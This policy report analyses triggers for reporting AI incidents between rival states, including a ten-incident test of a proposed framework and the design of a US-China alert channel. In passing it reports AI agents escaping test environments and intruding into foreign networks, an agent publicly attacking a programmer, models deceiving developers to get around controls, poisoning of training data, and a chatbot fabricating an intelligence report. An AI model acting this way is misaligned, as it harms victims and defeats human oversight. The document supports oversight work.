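| 1. Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, discard it |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | The framework excludes no field, not even the military |
| 3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model leaked? Has the developer lost the ability to stop a system? | Yes to any: escalate at once |
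| 4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? | If so, assess the group as one incident |
| 5. Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6. Is harm crossing borders? | Escalate if it has already occurred in two countries, if containing it needs action abroad, or if it is irreversible; otherwise alert |
| 7. Does irreversible harm in one country affect others? | Escalate |
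| 8. Did people narrowly avoid severe harm from a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert; otherwise discard |

An alert only passes on information or offers help, while escalation mobilises an international response. A broad trigger between two rivals would need the same two levels.

The third question works like the short list of diseases that governments must always report to WHO. It applies before anyone has confirmed harm, so A would have to escalate the runaway agent case on Monday, as soon as its engineers found they could not stop it.

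Gomez and colleagues left out intent because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. This would help rival states, since one could report an AI agent without first having to say that its release was an accident, and without the other having to believe it.

The framework measures irreversible harm with a number, D, between 0 and 1, which is the share of the change that nobody can undo. Officials estimate D at four stages: stopping the spread, regaining control, restoring the technical system, and restoring the society around it. If nobody can regain control, D is 1 at that stage and at both later ones, because nobody can repair a system they cannot direct. At the first report, officials are to use the highest value that fits the evidence and revise it later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics. While the facts are uncertain, treating an incident as minor can permanently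 rule out some responses. Starting with the highest value produces more false alarms, which a suspicious rival may tolerate less well than a domestic regulator does.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the questions to ten documented incidents and varied the details to see what would change the result. Five incidents were escalated, two produced an alert and three were screened out.

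| Incident | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A group linked to the Chinese state uses Anthropic's Claude for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexual images of real people, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Psychological harm among heavy users of chatbots | Escalate |
| An influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
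| A network of over 280 websites plants pro-Kremlin stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| An exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
| An alleged ricin plot in India | Discard |
| Israeli military systems for choosing targets | Discard |
| OpenAI does not alert police to a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

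The same team wrote the criteria, picked the incidents and judged the results. They chose cases to cover different risks and probe the edges of the framework, which is a reasonable way to find faults in a draft, and they say that other assessors might decide differently. But the test cannot show how often the criteria would be right. Unlike the study of the disease rules by Edelstein and colleagues, it had no separate experts to judge which incidents deserved an international response. Even if the ten incidents had been a random sample and every result correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

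Some of the results are also hard to derive from the questions as written. The military case dropped out because of a "military scope exclusion", although the framework excludes no field. Gomez and colleagues rate it the most severe of the ten, so without the exclusion it would have escalated. In the ricin case nobody knew whether AI had played a part, and the instructions for the first question are to keep such an incident under review, not to discard it. The agent that attacked the programmer had no identified developer or operator, so nobody had confirmed that they could stop it. Read literally, the third question would require escalation, not an alert.

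Of the ten, that agent is the most similar to the one on A's foreign servers. If the people who wrote the criteria can reach a result that their text does not clearly support, duty officers in two rival capitals will disagree more often, as the disease officials did over Annex 2. Agreeing on worked examples along with the wording would help.

Gomez and colleagues give conflicting reasons for escalating the Grok images case. They first write that the harm became severe enough once they added the images together. Elsewhere, they write that neither this case nor the psychological harm case reached level 4 in any category, and that both escalated only because the harm crossed borders. They conclude that the severity scale barely works for this kind of harm because its upper levels describe tangible damage. The scale also does not consider whether victims are children, although nearly a tenth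 of the content that researchers recovered showed minors.

### Triggers that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues' main criticism of existing laws is that most triggers require confirmed harm. Under California's law, theft of model weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Only the fourth trigger requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

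The developer is poorly placed to apply such a test because it may see the weights leave its servers but will not see what the thieves do with them. A hospital abroad might see the damage but be unable to connect it to the theft. By the time someone makes the connection, it may be too late to change passwords, block traffic or warn other targets.

Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate without confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. They think weapons assistance, leaked weights and loss of control meet all three conditions. The European code of practice is closer to this approach than the Californian law, because an escaped model can trigger the code's five-day reporting deadline.

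An earlier trigger produces more notices about incidents that cause no harm. Suppose A's developers lose control of an agent for an hour 20 times a year, and one of those agents attacks B. If the trigger is loss of control, B receives 20 notices, each with a 5 percent chance of concerning the agent that attacks. B will not disconnect its hospitals over a 5 percent chance, because its threshold for acting is 50 percent. If the trigger is confirmed harm, B receives one notice that is certainly true but arrives after the attack.

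B can still use the early notices if it has a cheap response. In the first section's example, an attack would cost B 10 billion dollars. If B could stop it by spending 100 million on searching its logs and blocking the agent's known methods, the spending would be worthwhile whenever the probability of attack exceeded 1 percent. B can search for the agent only if the notice describes how it behaves, so a pre-harm trigger suits a rule that also specifies what the notice must contain. Gomez and colleagues put loss of control in their strongest category immediately. Between rivals, it might work better to begin with an alert and escalate if the developer has not regained control after a few hours.

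### Many small incidents

Laws that assess each incident separately miss harm that builds up across incidents. One Grok image might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but millions of them together might rate 4 or 5. California's catastrophe threshold refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding several together.

Under the fourth question, officials combine incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set time of each other. The limit is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or software component. It is about 60 days when different systems are used in the same way or on the same kind of people, and about 90 days when different models develop the same behaviour. Suppose agents built on one model escape their test environment on 1 March and again on 20 March, and engineers stop them within minutes each time. Officials would count the two escapes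 as one incident and assess their combined harm. If the second escape came on 10 April, 40 days after the first, officials would assess it separately.

These windows are short. The EU rules that inspired the idea have banks add up related computer failures over six months. Investigators linked the parts of the Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened, when every window had closed, and the framework has no way to reopen one. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their categories of cause omit a common adversary, the most obvious link between those incidents.

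If the same flaw caused small escapes in the laboratories of rival states A and B, neither government would see the pattern from its own reports. To detect it, they would have to share reports of incidents too small to trigger a notification. A monthly list of minor events might be enough, and it would also give each side a record for judging the other's reporting.

Legal wording also makes some triggers hard to apply quickly. One European trigger is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer cannot decide in two days whether that has happened, a question that could take a court two years. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on measurable stand-ins. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on the reporting duty by August 2025, but it did not release a draft for comment until late September (European Commission,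 *AI Act*, 2025).

A shorter, later version of the study, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds a fourth fault: the laws are written for incidents that have a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm is always present and always crosses borders, so the sixth question would either escalate it permanently or lead officials to stop paying attention. Banks deal with fraud, which also never stops, by setting a normal level of losses and reporting sharp rises above it. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI, where each developer now in effect decides for itself what level is normal.

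### Who told whom

Real incidents give some idea of what happens when reporting triggers are missing or easy to avoid. Anthropic's account of the espionage case has the most complete timeline. In mid-September 2025 the company detected that a group it attributed to the Chinese state was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. Over the next ten days it closed accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after the discovery.

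California's law was not yet in force. Gomez and colleagues say the campaign crossed a red line under that law, but this is hard to reconcile with the law's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The European code's five-day deadline may have applied, but reports under it are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made one. The case fits none of the three immediate triggers, because Anthropic never lost control of its model. A rule that covered only accidents would have missed this campaign, in which people deliberately used a working system to attack other countries.

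In January 2026, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, some of which could have let an attacker take over agents with permission to spend money. The researchers were outsiders with no duty to report the exposure, but they did, and it ended within hours. Laws aimed at AI model developers would not have covered it, because the data belonged to the platform's operator, which does not develop models.

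In the Canadian case, a company had to decide whether to warn people in another country. OpenAI's systems flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company closed the account. It did not contact the police because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent threat. The user later carried out the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Gomez and colleagues exclude the incident because the AI detected the danger and did not cause it, but it is still instructive for disclosure rules. Although OpenAI had a threshold before the event, it had written the threshold itself and applied it in private, so the result was close to a discretionary warning.

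The first section's two intrusions by OpenAI's models, into another company and into Australia's healthcare systems, more closely resemble the runaway agent. The table compares how the triggers would apply to such a case.

| Trigger | Whether it would require a report |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, because no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 |
| European code of practice | Probably, within five days, if the breach was serious and the code covers the model |
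| California, SB 53 | Only if the loss of control hurt somebody, or the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe |
| Gomez and colleagues' third question | Yes, as soon as the developer could not confirm that it could stop the model |

A model could break into another company's systems without triggering a report in the state where its developer is based. The gap is wider when the victim is abroad. None of the laws entitles Australia, a U.S. ally, to be told by the U.S. or California government about an American model in its hospitals' systems. A rule between the U.S. and Australia would have to count the reporting deadline from when the developer noticed the problem. Otherwise, the government of the country under attack may be the first to find out.

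OpenAI itself announced the break-in at the other company, and Australia's government announced the one in its healthcare systems. Neither announcement shows how many similar intrusions remain secret. Any test of triggers on public incidents, including the test on ten cases, has the same weakness because it omits the incidents that stayed secret, which are the ones a trigger most needs to catch.

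### Conditions that somebody can observe

A reporting trigger works only if whoever must report can see that its condition has been met. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the study, Gomez and Machado recommend walking through each type of incident step by step and asking who could see what, and when. Developers can see model weights leaving their systems and their own agents escaping. Police and intelligence services are more likely to learn of a weapons plot. French government analysts, journalists and a media-auditing company pieced together the Russian influence campaign. Three of its four incidents left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems, so a reporting duty on developers would not have caught those three even with full compliance.

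A state can also avoid having to report incidents by limiting its own ability to detect them. The European duty starts when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. The usual remedy is a separate duty to monitor. The EU has one for high-risk systems, but the July amendments give the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan. Between states, the equivalent would be an agreed list of logs that state A's developers must keep, with some way for state B to check that they exist.

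Unlike a disease outbreak or a missile launch, an AI system may itself interfere with efforts to observe it. California's trigger for deceptive models depends on the developer discovering the deception, so a developer that a model has fully deceived has nothing to report. The third question, as Gomez and colleagues word it, handles this better. A developer that cannot confirm its ability to stop the system must answer yes and report, even if it has seen nothing go wrong. The question would be more useful if developers had to test that ability regularly, since an untested shutdown procedure is weak evidence that they can stop the system.

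### Incidents just below the threshold

Precise triggers are easier to apply and to check, but they also let the sender know exactly what it can do without reporting. In the invented rule for A and B, the clock starts when a developer has been unable to stop an agent for one hour. Suppose A has 40 escapes a year, and the time until engineers regain control is spread evenly between zero and two hours. A should then report 20 of them to B. If officials in A can record each time as 15 minutes shorter than it was, they can avoid reporting the 5 escapes that lasted between 60 and 75 minutes.

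Those five are the shortest of the reportable escapes, and an agent that runs loose for a week will still be over the limit. Slightly understating the figures therefore does limited damage if the measured quantity rises with the danger. Time is only a rough measure of danger, since an agent might copy itself to a thousand machines in 50 minutes. A second trigger, such as the number of outside machines entered, would catch that case.

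Other evasions can hide more serious incidents. A developer could regain control briefly at minute 55 and start a new clock when it loses control again. It could claim that it was able to stop the agent all along and chose to watch it. It could attribute two related escapes to different causes, so that officials never add them together. Gomez and colleagues note that an analysis of gaps could help people exploit them, but judge this risk low because the legal texts are already public. Companies with good lawyers can already read those texts, though, so the risk comes from the gaps themselves.

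A vague trigger such as "a serious loss of control" would leave no line to stay just below, but it would let A call almost any escape minor, as governments can when they judge an outbreak under Annex 2. It is probably better to keep the precise trigger and have A also send B a regular count of the escapes below it, grouped by length. In the example, an honest A would record about five escapes between 45 and 60 minutes. If A shortened the longer ones by 15 minutes, it would record about ten. An honest A would record ten or more in only about 2 percent of years, so a count that high would give B good reason to ask questions.

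This check works only if A has dozens of escapes a year and does not falsify the shorter ones too. It would do little for the theft of a model's weights, which might happen once in several years and has no natural scale for identifying near misses.

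## Whether the United States and China could bind themselves

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to have a channel for AI incidents but left nearly everything about its use open. Two willing governments could go much further by writing a precise trigger for disclosure and backing it with a regular count of near misses.

### What the two governments announced

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The last such talks were in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes that meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

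On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, and that a day later Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

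The two governments announced the outcome in separate statements on 25 and 26 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted by ChinaTechNews, provides for "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the same clause with "AI" in place of "SI", as one sentence in the seventh of eight points. Neither version includes the word "notification", which was in the American proposal.

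Bessent described the channel more fully in a speech on 10 November, saying it would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

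Measured against the parts of a disclosure rule, the public record on the channel looks like this.

| Part | What the governments have said | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; Bessent added that they must be serious and involve the sender's models | A definition |
| Deadline | "Promptly", in Bessent's account | A number of hours |
| Operator | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI talks | The offices that would send and receive |
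| Content | Nothing | Everything |
| Exceptions | Nothing | Everything |
| Duty to send | None; either country may alert the other | A duty |
| Duty to reply | None | A duty |

On paper, the United States and China have only a communication line for discretionary warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, so one could misread a technical failure as an attack.

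Even Bessent's phrase about a country's own models leaves a large gap. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so a criminal group in a third country could launch an agent built on one of them. Beijing could say the model stopped being China's when its weights went public, and it might not know about the incident. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the dialogue still has to settle.

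The choice of operator also matters because a quarrel over tariffs could close a channel that stays within trade talks. China's commerce ministry said that He Lifeng and Bessent held the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, finds no clear operator on the Chinese side and identifies the main dispute as who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. By this account, Beijing does not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

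### A line that nobody has to use

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already proposed a channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the May summit. The channel would be "Communication-only and voluntary, imposing no enforceable commitments". It would carry technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. It would not carry accusations about who was responsible, and attacks that one state attributes to the other would be handled elsewhere.

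Elmgren and Koh's argument is mostly about what the two governments would accept. Beijing has asked for concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements with Washington. They think the best protection against either side making such demands is a channel that both want for its own sake. They also note that domestic reporting of AI incidents is immature in both countries. A binding rule would have to wait until that reporting improves, but a voluntary channel could open now.

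Doubts that the United States and China could bind themselves rest mainly on the record of their existing hotlines. China did not answer calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The separate telephone link between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice, so a government that learned on Tuesday that an AI agent was loose could not use it to speak to the other until Thursday. China also left the defence link idle in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

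This is good evidence for a faster line with technical staff at both ends, but not for a voluntary one. The hotline and the defence link are voluntary, and they failed because taking a call was a political act. In 1999, 2001 and 2022 China had a grievance, and refusing to talk was a way to show it. The balloon incident is closer to an AI accident, because China was the side with something to explain. It publicly described the balloon as a stray civilian airship only after the Pentagon had announced its presence.

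A written notice avoids part of this problem because nobody has to answer a telephone to receive it. The American and Russian centres that pass on launch notices work this way, and an officer who sends a notice under standing orders is not making a political gesture. Elmgren and Koh propose a channel with some of the same qualities. The two sides would use it regularly between emergencies and house it in civilian agencies, such as the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, with support from technical agencies. Three tiers would govern when and how each side uses it. But the channel would be voluntary, so officials would have no obligation to send a notice.

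A's silence reassures B less if A has no duty to disclose accidents. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A has had a serious accident. If A voluntarily discloses four in ten such accidents, silence lowers B's estimate only to 13 percent. If a rule raised the share to eight in ten, silence would lower the estimate to about 5 percent. The accidents A discloses voluntarily are likely to be those in which it needs B's help, and B would probably believe those warnings even without a rule. The rule is therefore most useful for accidents that threaten B and embarrass A.

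China's refusal to sign a launch notification agreement with the United States gives Elmgren and Koh a strong reply. A government that will not promise to announce its planned launches may well refuse to promise to disclose accidents. A legal duty also does not guarantee that messages will continue, since Russia stopped sending the data that New START required.

The disagreement then depends partly on how likely a binding agreement is. If a voluntary line would lead to reports of four accidents in ten and a rule to reports of eight, and the two governments could have only one of them, holding out for the rule would be better only if the chance of getting it were more than half the chance of getting the voluntary line. On present evidence, the chance of getting the rule is probably lower than that. But the governments may not have to choose. Elmgren and Koh want to leave room to widen their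 channel's scope, and Elmgren's later proposal with Godek already includes notification procedures and a review after each incident. Supporters of a rule worry that a publicly launched voluntary line would take away the pressure to agree on anything stricter.

The later proposal also has a weak precedent. Godek and Elmgren model their standing dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings too after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

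### Five ways to take the decision away from the sender

A government that wanted others to believe its warnings could give up some of its freedom to withhold them. It has five ways to do this, but each leaves someone able to stop a warning.

| Device | Who could still stop the message | How the other side would notice | What the device exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty duty to notify | Leaders, who control the office that sends | Only if the incident comes out some other way | Whatever the agreement says a notice must contain |
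| Domestic law that obliges companies to report | The government that receives the companies' reports | Leaks, lawsuits, published totals | Companies' models and customers, to their own government first |
| Outside body that may publish | The sender, by telling the body nothing; member states, by leaning on its staff | The body publishes, or announces that a question has gone unanswered | Depends on how well the body keeps secrets |
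| Automatic data from monitored systems | Whoever can switch off the monitors or move work elsewhere | The data stop | The most: the scale and timing of AI work, perhaps users' data |
| Reciprocity, with suspension for a missed notice | Either government | Only with an independent means of discovery | The same as the notices themselves |

A treaty duty to disclose incidents would change less than it appears to. An American president can make most international agreements without the Senate, and a successor can leave them as easily. In China, no court would order the leadership to send a notice. Bessent told his New York audience that the relationship between the two presidents now defines relations between the countries, but a disclosure rule has to last after both have left office. Still, a treaty would give the duty officer an order to follow and make concealment a breach of the agreement.

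A narrower duty, to reply when asked, might bind better. The September texts contain no such duty, and that omission could matter more than the missing trigger. B cannot tell whether A has failed to report an accident, because B does not know whether one happened. But if B asks, "Did one of your agents enter this hospital's network on Monday?", it can see whether an answer arrives within 24 hours. WHO already questions governments this way about outbreaks. A could still lie, and every government that the IAEA asked about the ruthenium cloud denied responsibility. But B can later test a specific denial against logs, and many governments that would keep quiet about an accident would hesitate to make a false denial.

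Courts and inspectors can enforce domestic law, but no treaty between the United States and China will have them. The drawback of domestic law is that a company reports to its own government, whose officials decide whether to share the report. One remedy is to require the company to warn foreign victims directly, as Anthropic chose to do when it found Chinese state hackers using its software.

Some existing laws would make a disclosure commitment harder to keep. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 forbid giving information on an undisclosed flaw in a network product to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. A Chinese company whose AI agent had broken into foreign hospitals through such a flaw would break the law if it told the hospitals how the agent got in. Beijing would have to write an exception before it could promise useful notices.

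Domestic law would also bind the two countries unequally. American companies face journalists, whistleblowers and lawsuits, so a hidden report has a fair chance of becoming public, though not always quickly. EconoTimes reports that one of OpenAI's models entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, and that the prime minister announced the breach in September. A foreign government would have far less chance of learning that a Chinese ministry had withheld a report. The United States might therefore reveal more than it learned, and American negotiators would object to that.

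An outside body could help B more than A's own promises would. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain that governments often keep intelligence about another state's nuclear violations to themselves, because releasing it would reveal how they got it. An international organisation can ease this problem if it can analyse the evidence and keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson found that when the IAEA strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

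The same dilemma would arise over AI accidents. If B discovers A's runaway agent by spying on A's networks, it cannot say what it knows. If B could pass the evidence to a discreet body, that body could ask A about the accident without revealing that B was the source. A would then have to consider that others might already know about any accident, which, as in Dye's model, makes silence less attractive.

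States would soon stop giving evidence to a body that published all of it. The body would work better if it could publish only when a state had missed the deadline for answering a question. Carnegie and Carson also warn that secrecy lets the best-informed states quietly influence the organisation and leaves outsiders unable to check its conclusions. The United States and China have the largest intelligence services, and each would supply most of the evidence against the other.

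Finding a body that both countries accept looks harder than designing one. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new channel followed the American preference for narrow safety alerts over China's broader multilateral approach. Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesperson, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service. The same reporter noted that China had recently founded an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The United States, which left the WHO in January, is unlikely to report its AI accidents to either the UN or the new organisation.

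Sending data automatically would remove the official from the process. A's laboratories could run a monitor that sends B a signed message every hour confirming that no alarm has gone off. They could also send B a daily fingerprint of their logs, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. If B later asked for a particular day's logs, it could use the fingerprint to check that they had not been changed since that day. This would catch later editing, but not a log that was incomplete from the start.

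A could most easily evade the monitors by doing its dangerous work on unmonitored machines. Suppose B's prior for an accident is 20 percent, and 90 percent of accidents would happen on monitored machines and set off the alarm. An all-clear then lowers B's estimate to about 2 percent. If A moves its riskiest experiments so that 80 percent of accidents would happen elsewhere, the same all-clear lowers the estimate only to 17 percent. B would need to know which machines the monitors cover and what A does with the rest, which is close to asking for a full description of A's AI programme. Neither government has offered anything like that, and nothing in the September texts suggests it.

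Reciprocity, in which each side sends notices for as long as the other does, is the most familiar device and needs the least trust. The earlier example suggests that it is a weak incentive to report AI accidents. In that example, A loses 20 by reporting an accident and gains a net 3 a year from the arrangement. If A values each year's benefits at 90 percent of the previous year's, it would lose 27 if the arrangement ended permanently. A would then report only if the chance of discovery were at least 20 in 27, or 74 percent. If the penalty were a ten-year suspension, A would lose only 17.6, so it would hide the accident even if discovery were certain.

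Suspension also hurts B, the side that imposes it, because B stops receiving notices too. It would work better for duties that B can observe, such as replying to questions, sending a monthly count of minor incidents, or announcing tests on the open internet. B can see a failure in these duties at once and respond in kind for a month without destroying the whole arrangement.

Combining the devices would help because they have different weaknesses. A duty to reply makes refusal visible, fingerprints make a false reply risky, and a confidential body lets B ask questions that it could not otherwise safely ask. But none of them obliges A to disclose an accident that B does not suspect.

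### What a rule that must fire would cost

A binding rule would require a government to disclose an incident even at a bad moment, while discretionary warnings let it choose what to reveal. Governments have at least three serious reasons to fear such a requirement.

The most immediate problem is disclosing a software flaw before it is repaired. If A's agent enters B's hospitals through an unknown weakness in common software, a full notice within six hours gives B's hackers a working method of attack days before the software's maker can fix it. A's own hospitals probably run the same software. The rule could require an early notice that gives signs of intrusion and a protective step, such as blocking certain traffic, and leave the description of the flaw until after the repair. However, even the early notice would help skilled attackers find the flaw.

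A may also not want the flaw repaired. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the software flaws it discovers or keep them for intelligence work. An automatic notice would bypass that process in some cases. Intelligence agencies on both sides would resist that and would have a say in drafting the exceptions.

A notice can also reveal how far ahead or behind a country is. If A reports that a model escaped a sealed test environment by chaining three flaws that no human had found, B learns what A's best model can do. The country with the stronger models presumably has more of these accidents, so a rule worded the same for both countries would hurt it more. This is presumably why Elmgren and Koh insist that the channel should give neither side an advantage. A report of stolen weights instead reveals a weakness and shows other thieves which laboratory is worth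 trying.

Less detailed notices would reduce both drawbacks. A notice could state which systems are at risk and what to do, and leave out how the model escaped. But B needs to know something about how the agent behaves in order to search for it, so every detail A removes to protect its lead makes the warning less useful.

Officials would also learn something from the number of notices. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British research organisation, of 306 cases of AI escaping its operators' control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Most were presumably minor. A well-staffed office could handle that many, since the American and Soviet centres exchanged about five messages a day in their first year. But the volume might frighten the politicians who read the summaries. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations of a rule can weaken it, because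 governments may conclude that the rule is failing or that they need to protect themselves. Frequent accident reports could persuade each government that the other cannot control its models, and make both less willing to slow down.

Military systems are the hardest case. In spring 2026, an American special operations analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, according to a CNN investigation that Huxiu summarises. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party had assembled when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The story came out on 18 September, two days before Bessent made his proposal. Huxiu suggests a connection, but neither government has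 confirmed one, and the dates alone are weak evidence.

The near-boarding of a ship because a chatbot made something up may be the closest that an AI error has come to causing a clash between the United States and China, and hardly any version of the rule would have produced a notice. No defence ministry would willingly tell a rival about such a mistake. Elmgren and Koh's channel is for civilian agencies. Godek and Elmgren would send military AI problems in the physical world to existing defence channels, which include the slow telephone link. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It could cover such errors, but the Chinese text does not mention AI when it refers to the memorandum.

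An exemption for military systems is therefore close to certain, and it would make A's silence less reassuring to B. Suppose A complies perfectly but 30 percent of serious accidents fall under the exemption. If B initially puts the chance of a serious accident at 20 percent, silence lowers that estimate to 0.06 / 0.86, or 7 percent, instead of zero. Silence is even less reassuring if A can decide after an accident what counts as military. The same companies sell models to offices and armed forces, so A could describe an escaped agent as part of a defence project. It could even claim that the agent's intrusions were a deliberate operation, which no rule would oblige it to report.

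One partial remedy from the literature on escape clauses is to let a state use an exemption only if it announces that it is doing so and accepts a penalty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study trade agreements that let governments break their promises for a time under heavy domestic pressure. Such agreements are easier to reach and last longer if the penalty for using the clause is suitable. Governments use the clause constantly if the penalty is too light, and break the agreement instead if it is too heavy.

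Suppose A loses 20 by fully reporting an ordinary accident, 60 by fully reporting one in a military system, and 40 on average by hiding either, allowing for the chance of discovery. Without an escape clause, A reports the ordinary accident and hides the military one. Now suppose A can send a blank notice, disclosing only that something reportable has happened and that it is withholding the details.

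| Price of a blank notice | Ordinary accident | Military accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | blank notice | blank notice |
| 30 | full report | blank notice |
| 50 | full report | hidden |

If sending a blank notice carries a penalty of 30, B hears of every accident, though not always what happened. The penalty could come from a quota, such as two blank notices in five years, or from a duty to give a full account within 90 days. B would not learn from a blank notice which networks to protect, but the notice would justify putting more people on watch, and B could still take silence to mean that no accident had happened.

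International human rights law already has a somewhat similar rule. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government that suspends certain rights in an emergency must immediately tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why. Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011) found in *Emergency and Escape* that stable democracies and countries whose judges effectively oversee the executive were most likely to make these declarations, because declaring helps a government justify itself to its own courts and voters. The US government has to justify itself in this way and China's largely does not, so the United States might issue blank notices fairly often and China rarely. Washington would then have to work out whether China was having fewer military accidents or declaring fewer of them.
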